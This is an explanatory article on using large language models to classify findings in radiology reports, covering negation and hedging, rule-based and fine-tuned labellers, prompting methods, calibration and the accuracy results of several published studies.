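# Using large language models to classify medical imaging reports: reliability, calibration and human review

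## What is report labelling, and why give the job to a language model?

Report labelling means reading the text of a medical imaging report and sorting it into predefined categories, such as whether a collapsed lung is present, absent or uncertain. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and scans, write these reports in ordinary prose, but hospitals and researchers often need the content in a form a computer can count. For about two decades, most programs that did this, known as labellers, used hand-written rules or small models trained for the task. Since about 2023, research groups have increasingly used large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models can also attach a probability to each label, which a hospital might use to decide which reports to pass to a person (deferral). This works only if the probabilities match how often the labels are right (calibration).

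### What is in an imaging report

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests a format that starts with the patient, the examination and the clinical background. The radiologist then describes what the images show in a findings section. Unless the report is brief, it ends with an "impression" or "conclusion" that gives a diagnosis where possible and suggests any follow-up. McCoubrie (2026), in *The rules of actionable reporting*, calls the conclusion the only section that busy clinicians are guaranteed to read.

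Radiological societies have recommended fixed fields and standard terms for more than a decade. Yet Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* that most reports are still narratives, and that their format and vocabulary vary between hospitals and between radiologists. The archive they worked on, at one university hospital in Munich, held 2,186,982 reports, which is too many to read by hand to count the patients with a particular finding, such as a broken rib.

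Searching for a word such as "fracture" is a poor way to label reports, because a report can mention a finding without saying the patient has it. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, collected 6,000 reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital and examined 11,480 occurrences of important diagnostic keywords. In 39% of them, the sentence either denied the finding or raised it without connecting it to anything abnormal. The researchers chose the reports by keyword, so the figure does not describe an average report, but a search also selects reports by keyword. A search for "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) also misses reports where the radiologist typed "cariomegaly" or wrote "mildly enlarged heart".

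### Four possible labels

Here is an invented chest X-ray report:

> Findings: The heart is normal in size. Small left pleural effusion. Patchy opacity at the right lung base. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: Small left pleural effusion. Right basal opacity, cannot exclude pneumonia.

A common scheme gives each finding on a fixed list one of four labels:

| Finding | Words in the report | Label |
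|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | "Small left pleural effusion" | Present |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can collapse it) | "No pneumothorax" | Absent |
| Pneumonia | "cannot exclude pneumonia" | Uncertain |
| Rib fracture | none | Not mentioned |

Research papers usually call these positive, negative, uncertain and blank. Even in this short report, the answer depends on which part the labeller reads. The impression doesn't mention pneumothorax, so a labeller that reads only the impression would return "not mentioned", whereas the full text supports "absent".

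"Not mentioned" is the hardest of the four to interpret. According to *All About Your Radiology Report*, a patient guide on RadiologyInfo.org, when a report doesn't mention a part of the body, the radiologist has usually looked at it and found no problem. But radiologists also leave out things they saw. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a report that states "congestive heart failure" but never mentions the enlarged heart that commonly goes with it.

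Reports often don't mention a finding at all, and counting those reports as "absent" changes the results considerably. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) lists automatic labels for 190,460 chest X-ray reports from Stanford, in which 64% of reports had no mention of pneumothorax and 95% had no mention of fracture. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Stanford dataset, gives pneumothorax as negative in 89% of studies. That figure seems to combine the 64% that don't mention pneumothorax with about 25% that explicitly rule it out.

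### Negation and hedging

Plain denials are easy to spot, but it is harder to work out which findings they cover. In "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", the "no" covers both findings, yet the rules that Irvin and colleagues wrote marked the fracture as present. "No change of tumor" contains a "no", but the tumour is still there. A report can also describe an absence without using a negative word, as in "Interval removal of PICC lines", which means that a catheter is gone.

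Hedging is worse, because similar words can mean different things. Weng and colleagues contrast two sentences from their reports. In one, an acute infarct (a fresh stroke) in the right cerebellum "cannot be ruled out", which a clinician should hear about. In the other, a liver tumour "cannot be excluded by noncontrast CT", which describes a limit of the scan and would be true of almost any patient who had one.

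Doctors do not fully agree on how strong the hedges are either. Rabaey and colleagues had four language models compare 42 common hedging phrases in pairs and built a ranking from the results. Two radiologists then set the ends of the scale at about 17% for "less likely" and 84% for "most likely". When six doctors judged 50 pairs of phrases themselves, each agreed with the ranking 66% to 86% of the time. Hedging also varies widely by finding. In the study's 1,473 chest X-ray reports, 49% of the statements about pneumonia were tentative, compared with 1% of those about pneumothorax.

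Projects draw the line between "present" and "uncertain" in different places. The guidelines for MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays and reports, count "likely representing pneumonia" as present, while those for RadGraph, a scheme for marking up the same kind of text, treat any degree of doubt as uncertain (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?*). The 2026 study *Automated chest X-ray disease screening using large language models* counted even "cannot exclude" as diseased. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, but if a labeller follows one convention and its scorers follow another, it loses marks for sentences that it labelled as instructed.

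### From rules to prompts

CheXpert, which Irvin and colleagues built at Stanford, is the best-known rule-based labeller. It covers 14 categories and works in three steps. First, it searches the impression for phrases from a long list that radiologists compiled. Second, it checks each mention against rules for uncertainty, then negation, then uncertainty again, and counts the mention as positive if no rule matches. The first uncertainty check catches phrases like "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a negation rule for "exclude" would otherwise mark as negative. Third, it combines the mentions in each category, with positive taking priority over uncertain, and uncertain over negative.

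Rules only work on wording that their writers foresaw. When Fytas and colleagues ran CheXpert on 650 reports from Cambridge, it did very badly on lung lesions. Radiologists there often write "lung lesion", but CheXpert only had rules for more specific terms, such as masses and nodular opacities.

CheXbert, which Smit and colleagues published a year after CheXpert, replaced the rules with BERT, a small language model that outputs a score for each category instead of writing text. They trained it first on labels that CheXpert had produced in bulk, then on 1,000 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, plus copies machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports it reached an F1 of 0.798, against 0.743 for CheXpert. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms.) A radiologist, scored against a colleague's labels, got 0.805.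 Even a version trained only on CheXpert's output got some sentences right that CheXpert got wrong, including the one about the bony fracture. But CheXbert can label only its 14 categories, and adding another means collecting examples and training it again.

With a large language model, a person instead writes a prompt that lists the findings and defines the labels, and the model returns its answer as text. Instruction tuning makes this possible. After its first training, a model can only continue a text, so when given a report it may simply produce more report. Developers therefore train it further on examples that each contain an instruction, some input and a good answer, and adjust the model's weights whenever its predicted next word differs from the one in the answer. After enough varied examples, the model can usually carry out instructions for tasks that were not among them. Developers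 can also use the same method to train a model for a single task. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, tuned a small model called Qwen on chest X-ray reports paired with their correct labels.

On this standard task, accuracy gave little reason to switch. Abdullah and Kim's model scored 0.901 and CheXbert 0.905, a difference that was not statistically significant. Abdullah and Kim also argue that language models can process much longer reports than CheXbert, which is limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). That may matter for long CT reports, but it hardly matters for chest X-rays, where Smit and colleagues found that only three of 190,460 impressions exceeded the limit.

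The better argument for using a language model is flexibility. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Who labels best?* that language models can handle varied phrasing, uncertainty and negation with little task-specific training, and that hospitals could in principle reuse them across sites and languages. Adding a finding or changing how "likely" is labelled takes an edit to the prompt, although someone still has to check that the edit worked.

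### What a wrong label costs

How good a labeller has to be depends on what happens to the labels.

The largest use of report labels by volume is training models that interpret the images themselves. Irvin and colleagues labelled 224,316 chest X-rays from their reports, far more than radiologists could have annotated by hand. Scattered errors do limited damage in a dataset that large, but consistent errors are more serious because the image model learns them. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, reports that the rule-based labels in one widely used dataset, ChestX-ray14, were significantly less accurate than first claimed.

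Researchers also use labels to select patients for studies. Someone who reads the selected reports afterwards can remove a false inclusion in a few minutes, but won't see the patients the labeller missed. Fink and colleagues, who work on pulmonary embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung), warn that even minor systematic errors in labelling its presence or severity can bias a study of outcomes. In quality control, a department that tracks how often its scans show a clot can tolerate a steady error rate, but if the labeller misses more clots at one hospital than at another, any comparison between them is invalid.

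When flags affect a patient's care, a missed one could delay treatment. This could happen with pneumothorax, which the American College of Radiology lists among the findings that may need urgent communication. McCoubrie warns that once a hospital has an alert system, clinicians are tempted to read only the flagged reports, so a report that wrongly goes unflagged may be less likely to be read than if there were no system. Flagging every report would not solve this, because clinicians who receive too many alerts start to ignore them. Even a perfect labeller could produce too many alerts under the College's categories, since 46% of emergency reports in a study McCoubrie cites contained something that qualified.

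### How to score a labeller

Researchers measure this against a reference standard, which is a set of expert labels. For CheXpert, two radiologists each labelled 1,000 reports independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. The labels usually record what the report says, not whether the patient has the condition. Fink and colleagues state that if the radiologist overlooked a clot and wrote "no embolism", the correct label is "absent".

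Suppose that experts have labelled 1,000 reports, that 50 of them describe a pneumothorax, and that a labeller produces these invented results:

| | Experts: present | Experts: not present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller: present | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Labeller: not present | 5 | 895 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of reports in which the finding is truly present, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of those true cases that the labeller found, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of its "present" labels that were right, here 45 of 100, or 45%. The false-positive rate is the share of reports without the finding that it wrongly labelled "present", here 55 of 950, or about 6%. F1 combines precision and recall into a single number, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.60.

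Accuracy is the share of all labels that were right, which here is 940 of 1,000, or 94%. A "labeller" that ignored the text and answered "not present" every time would have a higher accuracy, 95%, without finding any cases of pneumothorax.

Real data can be this lopsided. Of the 897 definite statements about pneumothorax that Rabaey and colleagues counted, 854 (95.2%) were denials. Su, Babore and Kahn (2024), in *A Large Language Model to Detect Negated Expressions in Radiology Reports*, tested whether a rule-based program, medspaCy, could tell which of 2,800 medical terms the reports had negated. It was right 77% of the time, whereas always answering "not negated" would have been right 86% of the time. Only 315 of the 884 terms that medspaCy marked as negated were actually negated.

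Precision also depends on prevalence. If the labeller in the table kept the same recall and false-positive rate but half of the reports described a pneumothorax, its precision would rise from 45% to about 94%. A figure from a specialist ward, or from a test set to which researchers added extra positive cases, is therefore a poor guide to precision in a general archive.

F1 also depends on prevalence, and it weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, though few hospitals would do so for a pneumothorax. It is also hard to compare across papers. On the 687 MIMIC-CXR test reports, CheXpert's average F1 is 0.743 in Smit and colleagues' paper and 0.886 in Abdullah and Kim's. CheXpert is a fixed set of rules, so most of that gap probably comes from how the two teams computed and averaged their scores. CheXbert's rise from 0.798 to 0.905 between the same two papers is harder to explain, because Fytas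 and colleagues warn that the released version differs from the one in the original paper and that its training reports may overlap with the test set.

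## How does a language model turn a report into a label?

A labelling program sends the language model a prompt containing the report, gets text back, and converts that text into labels. Developers can change the prompt, restrict the answers the model can give, or train the model further for the task.

### One report, step by step

Here is a simple prompt, with an invented chest X-ray report at the end:

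> Label the report below for five findings: pleural effusion, pneumothorax, pneumonia, rib fracture and enlarged heart.
>
> Answer "present" if the radiologist describes the finding, "absent" if the radiologist rules it out, "uncertain" if the radiologist raises it as a possibility, and "not mentioned" if the report does not refer to it.
>
> Return one label per finding in JSON format and nothing else.
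>
> Report: Heart size unchanged. Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Left basal opacity, possibly pneumonia.

JSON is a standard text format that pairs names with values, so that ordinary software can read them. A reasonable answer would be:

```
{"pleural effusion": "present",
 "pneumothorax": "absent",
 "pneumonia": "uncertain",
 "rib fracture": "not mentioned",
 "enlarged heart": "not mentioned"}
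```

The last label is debatable, because "heart size unchanged" does mention the heart but doesn't reveal whether it is enlarged.

Models do not always follow the definitions in a prompt. Fytas and colleagues told four models to answer "Undefined" for any finding that the report didn't mention. Three of the four often answered "No" instead, which was the label for findings that the radiologist had ruled out.

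A model can also answer in a form that the program doesn't accept, such as "no" instead of "absent", or a polite sentence before the data. Constrained decoding prevents this. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software removes the tokens that could not lead to a permitted answer and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose that after "pneumothorax" the model gives 60% to "no", 25% to "absent", 5% to "present" and 10% to other words that aren't permitted. After the removal and rescaling, "absent" has 83% and "present" has 17%. Since "no" meant the same as "absent", the 83% understates the probability that the model gave to that answer.

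Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an answer but not its accuracy, and it can force the model to choose a wrong answer when none of the permitted ones fits. The archive pipeline that Puttkammer and colleagues built in Munich and Berlin therefore always includes a "none of the listed options" answer.

Next, the program reads the JSON answer, checks that every finding has one permitted label, and stores the result. Some answers still fail this check, for example because the model reached its length limit halfway through. The Munich pipeline then has the model try again, up to three times. If there is still no valid answer, the safest course is to leave the report unlabelled, because recording "absent" would make a technical failure look like a healthy patient. About 3.5% of the reports in the Munich archive had no output, nearly all because no template fitted or a technical error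 occurred.

### Adding examples to the prompt

The prompt above is "zero-shot", meaning it contains instructions but no worked examples. A "few-shot" prompt adds a few reports with their correct answers, and the model tends to continue the pattern. Examples can settle questions that are hard to cover in a definition, such as whether "minimal if any effusion" counts as uncertain. But someone has to label the examples first, and they make every prompt longer.

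Developers can choose one set of examples by hand and use it for every report. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) did this for a related task, checking whether a report's conclusion matches its findings. In one example, the findings describe a mass in the left lung and the conclusion puts it in the right lung. The researchers started with three examples, one consistent and two with errors, then added three more so that the prompt covered every type of error.

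The program can also pick new examples for each report. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* (2026) compared four ways of choosing three examples for Dutch reports:

- a random choice for each report
- a fixed set that researchers picked to cover common values, rare cases and missing information
- the reports that share the most words with the new one
- the reports closest to it in meaning, which the program judges by converting each report into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the lists

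The word-sharing method uses Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both reports divided by the number that appear in either. "No right pneumothorax" and "Small right pneumothorax" share two of four words, so they score 0.5 despite having opposite meanings. Developers have to test whether such a pair helps or misleads the model.

No rule for choosing examples seems to work everywhere. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) tested several sets of examples on a related task, where a model grades the quality of reports. On one dataset, hand-picked examples of specific errors raised the correlation between the model's grades and the reference scores from 0.36 to about 0.45. On another, ten random examples did best, at 0.49, and some hand-picked sets did worse than no examples. Adding more examples did not consistently help.

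### Training the model for the task

Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts them through further training, as Abdullah and Kim did with Qwen. Updating all of a model's billions of weights takes a lot of memory, so developers often train a low-rank adapter instead.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. If *W* is one of these and *x* is its input, a list of numbers, the model computes *Wx*. With an adapter, developers freeze *W* and train two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, so the model computes *Wx + BAx*. In a model that represents each token with 5,120 numbers, a square matrix has about 26 million weights. If *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns (a "rank" of 16), together they have about 164,000 weights, or 0.6% as many. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16.

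Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used QLoRA to train a small model to imitate a larger one. They worked with 100 reports of lower-spine MRI scans, which experts had labelled for three types of narrowing at six levels of the spine. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, wrote four things for each possible narrowing: the best reason to think it was present, the best reason to think it was not, a conclusion and a probability. In one published example, the report describes a compressed nerve but doesn't name the condition, and the answer gives a probability of 60%.

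The researchers then discarded every answer that contradicted the experts' label, along with any that were long-winded, illogical or not in English. They trained a model with 13 billion weights on the rest. This smaller model produced about 29 unusable answers for every 100 usable ones before the training, and about one in 5,000 afterwards. It also labelled more accurately than the 70-billion-weight model that had generated its training answers, in about a twelfth of the time.

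The filter depends on accurate labels. For a second experiment on chest X-rays, Strong and colleagues had no expert labels for their training reports, so they filtered the answers with CheXpert's rule-based labels. If the large model's answer was correct and CheXpert's label was wrong, the filter would have discarded that answer.

In *RadAnnotate*, Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) also used QLoRA, but they trained four separate copies of the model Qwen2.5-7B. One copy finds anatomical terms such as "lungs". The other three find observations that are definitely present, definitely absent and uncertain, respectively. The researchers split the task because they expected a single model to learn the common types well at the expense of the rare ones. In the training data, 1,856 sentences contained a definite observation, but only 309 contained an uncertain one.

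Each training example consists of an instruction, a sentence, and a JSON list of the phrases to find, with the positions of each phrase's first and last characters. If the sentence contains no phrase of the right type, the correct answer is an empty list. Given "Left basal opacity, possibly pneumonia", the "uncertain" model should return the phrase about pneumonia and the "absent" model should return an empty list. The program uses the positions to match each phrase to the original text. When two models label the same words, the program keeps the label whose confidence score is furthest above the cut-off for its type.

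Shetty and colleagues split 425 reports into sentences, which gave them 2,425 training examples. They argue that a sentence in a radiology report usually makes sense on its own. That is mostly true, but a sentence like "This has now resolved" depends on the one before it.

The researchers also used language models to create more examples of the rare types. A program picked common medical keywords and retrieved two or three real, labelled reports that resembled them. A model called Mixtral used these as examples to write new one-sentence reports with labels, and a larger Qwen model checked and corrected the labels. This produced 3,050 synthetic reports, which helped most with uncertain findings when the researchers had only 50 real reports to train on.

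### Breaking the job into smaller questions

A single prompt works when every report describes a chest X-ray and the list of findings is short. The Munich archive contained hundreds of types of examination, so Puttkammer and colleagues first had to work out which template to fill in for each report. Two radiologists wrote the 150 templates, each listing the sections that a structured report of that type should have.

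Offering a model 150 options at once is inefficient, and models choose less accurately from long lists. The pipeline therefore has the model, gpt-oss-120B, make three choices in a row, each of which determines the options for the next. For a scan to look for a clot in the lung, it would choose "CT", then "chest", then the template for pulmonary embolism. At any step the model can reject the report because it is only a stub or no template fits. If the report covers several examinations, such as X-rays of both hands and both feet, the model can choose more than one template.

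The model then fills in the template without being shown any worked examples, and writes "not mentioned" wherever the report has no information. Many templates extend a shared base. The pulmonary embolism template, for example, adds to the general sections for a chest CT, so a researcher can search the same field in every chest CT report, whatever the reason for the scan. Most fields hold text rather than a fixed label such as "present" or "absent", so someone who wants to count cases of a finding may need another labelling step.

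When choices are made in sequence, later steps cannot correct an early mistake. Among reports on a single body region, 130 did not get the best template, and for 36 of those the error came at the first question. Patients with several diseases are a separate problem because each template centres on one main disease, so no single template is right for them.

*Enhancing chest X-ray datasets* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Mukherjee and Summers, 2024) describes MAPLEZ, a labeller that prompts a language model with short questions about 13 findings, one finding at a time. The model must answer most of the questions with "Yes" or "No", and each answer determines the next question. If a finding might be present, for example, the next questions cover its location and severity. In early tests, the model gave more precise answers about one finding than about several at once. The prompts also include synonyms,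 such as "cardiomegaly (enlarged cardiac/heart contours)" instead of "cardiomegaly" alone.

Answering all these questions took MAPLEZ about 40 seconds per report on two large graphics processors, even though most answers were no longer than four tokens. The researchers considered letting the model reason in writing before each answer, but this would have been too slow for hundreds of thousands of reports.

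RadPrompt, a method developed by Fytas and colleagues, prompts the language model to review its first answer. It relies on a second labeller, RadPert, which combines a small trained model with hand-written rules. The small model identifies the observations and body parts in a report and how they are related, and classifies each observation as present, absent or uncertain. The rules then convert this output into findings. For example, "enlarged" linked to "heart" is labelled as cardiomegaly.

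RadPrompt compares RadPert's labels with the language model's and writes a second prompt that lists where they agree and disagree. For each disagreement about a finding the report mentions, the prompt quotes the sentence that led to RadPert's label. If the model had labelled pneumonia "present" in the invented report, the second prompt would point to "possibly pneumonia" and suggest "uncertain". The prompt also warns the model that the suggestions may be wrong.

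On average, this improved the answers of all four models that Fytas and colleagues tested, mainly by helping them distinguish "absent" from "not mentioned". GPT-4 Turbo, which had confused the two least often, gained only about 2% and got worse at labelling atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). With Llama-2, the oldest model, the combination was less accurate than RadPert's rules alone.

### How to record doubt

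The simplest way to handle hedged wording is to give it its own label and list the phrases that qualify. Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, did this for German reports on X-rays of the collarbone, elbow and thumb. They gave GPT-4o a template with 25 to 29 findings per body part and had it mark each one "true", "false" or "uncertain". The prompt listed hedges in English and German, such as "possibly", "suspected" and "cannot be ruled out". Unlike the MIMIC-CXR guidelines, it also counted "most likely" as uncertain. "False" covered both findings the radiologist had ruled out and those the report didn't mention.

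Listing the phrases was not enough for GPT-4o to detect uncertainty reliably. It detected 71 of the 125 Aachen test reports in which a person found an uncertain label.

Kreutzer and colleagues needed a "true" or "false" for every finding because they wanted to use the labels to train a model that reads X-rays. They made one version of the training data in which "uncertain" became "true" and another in which it became "false". The two resulting image models performed about equally well, but the researchers note that this may only be because there were too few uncertain labels to make a difference.

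MAPLEZ has separate labels for two situations that CheXpert puts under one. "Uncertain" means that the radiologist was unsure, as in "possibly pneumonia". "Stable" means that the radiologist compared the finding with an earlier scan without making clear whether it is there, as in "heart size unchanged". The distinction matters most for enlarged hearts, which MAPLEZ labelled "stable" in 12% of the MIMIC-CXR cases, compared with 2.5% or less for each of the seven other findings that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues list.

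MAPLEZ also turns the wording into a percentage. It prompts the model to estimate from the report how likely another radiologist would be to see the finding in the same image, and encourages it to avoid round numbers. An older approach is to look up each phrase in a fixed table. The table that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used for comparison gives 70% for "likely" and "may", 50% for "possible" and "might", and 30% for "unlikely" and "not excluded". Probably few radiologists intend a 20-point gap between "may" and "might". MAPLEZ's percentages were somewhat closer than the table's to the probabilities that radiologists gave when they looked at the images, but were still off by about 22 points on average.

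This percentage differs from the chance that a label is correct. For "possibly pneumonia", the label "uncertain" is almost certainly right, while the chance that another radiologist would see pneumonia might be 50%. To catch labelling errors, a hospital needs to know how reliable the label is, but a doctor deciding whether to order another scan cares about how likely pneumonia is.

### Why many hospitals run the model themselves

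GPT-4o is a hosted model, so users send their text to the provider's servers. The developers of open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120B and Qwen2.5-7B, publish the weights, so a hospital can run these models on its own computers.

The usual reason for doing so is privacy. Fytas and colleagues could test only Llama-2 on their Cambridge reports, because their agreement with the hospital restricted the use of outside services. Even MIMIC-CXR, which contains no names, has terms that limit which cloud services researchers may use. Kreutzer and colleagues removed names, dates and patient numbers before they sent anything to GPT-4o, and then checked by hand that the removal had worked, which is feasible for several thousand reports but not for two million.

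A local model can also be cheaper. Puttkammer and colleagues processed their archive in about 1,680 hours on a single graphics processor. They estimate that a hosted model would have cost about $48,000 at mid-range prices and $120,000 at the highest prices. The hardware a local model needs varies widely. The model behind MAPLEZ needs about 150 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Strong and colleagues' small model needs about 6, which fits on an ordinary gaming card.

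Researchers who run the model locally can also read the probability of every permitted label and the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. A hosted service may return only the finished text, or the text with probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens. Strong and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations to produce a separate probability for each label.

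## How accurate are the labels, and what makes them change?

Language models label plainly stated findings almost as accurately as trained people do. They make more mistakes when they have to count, compare with an earlier scan or apply several rules at once. The labels also depend on the wording of the prompt, the language of the report, the hospital and the model, and changing the prompt can affect them as much as changing the model.

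### Chest X-ray reports

Dorfner, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Open-Source There Yet?*, tested whether open-weight models, which a hospital can run itself, were as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They used 450 reports from MIMIC-CXR, scored on four findings, and 500 from Massachusetts General Hospital, scored on 13. With a zero-shot prompt, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 0.975 on both sets. The best open-weight models reached 0.972 on MIMIC-CXR (Llama2-70B) and 0.952 on the Massachusetts reports (Qwen1.5-72B). Adding four labelled reports to the prompt raised Qwen's score on the Massachusetts reports to 0.965, while GPT-4's barely changed, at 0.973.

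These are "micro" F1 scores, which pool the labels for all findings into one score, so common findings and easy answers affect it most. Llama2-70B's 0.972 is higher than its F1 on any of the four findings, which ranged from 0.783 for pneumonia to 0.956 for atelectasis. That is only possible if the pooled score also counts correct "no" answers. A "macro" F1 gives every finding equal weight and separates the models more clearly. On the Massachusetts reports, GPT-4 had a zero-shot macro F1 of 0.921 and Qwen 0.835. Even GPT-4 scored only 0.706 on lung lesions.

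CheXbert, the small trained labeller, had a macro F1 of 0.755 on the same reports. That gap is much larger than on the standard MIMIC-CXR test, where language models gained almost nothing over it. The change of hospital probably doesn't explain the difference, because CheXbert did about as well in Massachusetts as on MIMIC-CXR for most of the four findings the two sets share. The gap was widest on other findings, such as enlarged hearts (where CheXbert scored 0.424) and tubes and other devices (0.570).

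Abdullah and Kim's tuned model, with only 464 million weights, matched CheXbert on the standard test set of 687 MIMIC-CXR reports. When they counted only the "present" and "absent" labels, the scores fell to 0.871 for their model and 0.873 for CheXbert, probably because this excluded many easy blanks. They also tried to test their argument that language models process long text better. They lengthened each report with reports from patients with similar X-rays, but their model's accuracy dropped because the extra text described other people.

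Strong and colleagues compared their tuned 13-billion-weight model with published results for OpenAI's models on MIMIC-500, a set of 500 chest X-ray reports with expert labels. They used only the impressions. The table gives F1 as a percentage for six of the ten findings, with the averages over all ten:

| Finding | Tuned 13B model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 92.7 | 85.5 | 67.2 |
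| Pneumothorax | 97.8 | 95.5 | 60.2 |
| Nodule | 86.4 | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Lung opacity | 88.2 | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Fracture | 80.0 | 88.9 | 93.9 |
| Pleural lesion | 77.8 | 90.0 | 95.1 |
| All ten, micro | 93.2 | 93.9 | 92.7 |
| All ten, macro | 90.5 | 92.8 | 89.6 |

The micro averages for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are within about one point of each other, but GPT-3.5 scores 35 points lower on pneumothorax, so a hospital looking for collapsed lungs would learn little from the average. GPT-3.5's lead on fractures and pleural lesions may be less meaningful, because both are uncommon and a few reports can change the score a lot.

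The tuned model's score of 93.2 comes from averaging the probability in its written answer with one from the small classifier on its activations (a hidden-state classifier). The 70-billion-weight model that generated its training answers scored 84.9 from its written answers alone.

### Longer reports and harder questions

Chest X-ray reports are short and have a fixed list of usual findings. The Munich archive that Puttkammer and colleagues processed with gpt-oss-120B was a harder test, because the model first had to choose among 150 templates. It picked exactly the same templates as a radiologist for 74.4% of 914 random reports. The researchers also counted a template as "appropriate" if it came from the right family, such as a general chest CT template instead of the one for pulmonary embolism. By that standard, the model chose appropriately for 87.7% of reports about a single body region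 but only 54.1% of those about several. Reports about several regions made up 16% of the test and 44% of the errors.

Five trainee radiologists corrected the templates that the model had filled in for 920 X-ray and CT reports. They left 88.7% of the 24,638 fields unchanged, but only 7.6% of X-ray reports and 25.6% of CT reports were right in every field. X-ray reports had about 19 fields on average and needed about three edits each. Many of the edits must have been small, since the corrected text was usually very close in meaning to the original. The trainees may have left some mistakes in place because they started from the model's output.

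The trainees flagged invented content in only 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. In the 100 reports with the largest differences, the main problem was usually that the model had left something out.

Models often miscount findings. *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports* tested Llama 3.1 70B on 947 Dutch reports from a memory clinic. For labels with categories, it used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each category, so a model that always gives the most common answer scores badly. Without examples, Llama scored 94% on the Fazekas score, a standard rating of damage to the brain's white matter that radiologists often record as a number. It scored 82% on whether the report mentioned an infarct (tissue that died from lack of blood), but it got the number of infarcts right in only 66% of reports.

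When the model and the human annotator both gave a number, the numbers almost always matched. Most errors came from confusing "none" with "not mentioned", the same mistake that Fytas and colleagues saw on chest X-rays. Merging the two answers raised balanced accuracy by up to 14 points for some findings. Giving the model three worked examples also helped, especially when the program chose reports that shared many words with the new one. The accuracy of infarct counts then rose to 81%.

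Judging change over time is harder still. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues, 2026) compared five locally run models with doctors and medical students on 300 German reports about cancer patients. The human coders were right 98.4% of the time about whether the cancer had spread to each organ, and the best model, gpt-oss-120B, was right 97.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 86.0% for the coders and 78.3% for gpt-oss-120B when they judged whether the cancer was responding to treatment.

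The first result understates the coders' lead. Only 193 of the 2,634 organ labels were positive, so answering "absent" every time would have been right 93% of the time. On F1, the coders led by 89.1% to 81.8%. In the treatment task, the models had most trouble with "stable disease", where gpt-oss-120B was right 59% of the time and the coders 74%. A report usually names the organs where the cancer has spread, but a reader may have to work out the response to treatment from several measurements, some up and some down.

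### A small trained model against large prompted ones

*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* contains the most detailed comparison of training with prompting. The model reads a report and returns a category, although its task, checking the conclusion against the findings, isn't labelling in the usual sense.

The researchers collected 30,633 cancer reports that 23 radiologists in Oxford had written over ten years. They set aside 3,000 for testing and treated the originals as correct. A program then made faulty copies by changing only the conclusion, in five ways:

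- swapping left and right (1,767 reports)
- changing the location, such as "lung" to "liver" (1,523)
- changing the severity, such as "mildly" to "markedly" (1,698)
- replacing a conclusion that described disease with one that found none, or the reverse (512)
- using the conclusion from another report (3,000)

This gave 11,500 test reports, of which 8,500 contained an error. The main score was the average of the share of errors caught (with each of the five error types counting equally) and the share of correct reports that the model left alone.

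The small models were versions of BERT, the same type of model as CheXbert, and the researchers trained them from scratch in three stages. The models first learned to guess hidden words in about 24,500 Oxford reports, then to distinguish real pairs of findings and conclusions from random pairs, and finally to spot errors that the program had inserted. The researchers compared the small models with Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, which they ran locally and tried with 12 prompts each.

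| Model | Balanced accuracy | Errors caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 6 million weights | 75.9% | 60.6% | 9.1% |
| BERT, 15 million weights | 94.4% | 94.7% | 5.8% |
| BERT, 94 million weights | 94.6% | 97.3% | 7.9% |
| Gemma, best prompt | 81.8% | 82.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen, best prompt | 83.3% | 83.4% | 14.3% |
| Llama, best prompt | 84.0% | 84.6% | 14.2% |

A model with 15 million weights beat one with 70 billion by ten points. Most of its advantage came from the first stage of training, on ordinary reports. Without the first two stages, it scored 56.5%, not much better than guessing. The larger model, Llama, also reached 94.4% when the researchers fine-tuned it with a low-rank adapter, although the adapter alone had more than 200 million weights.

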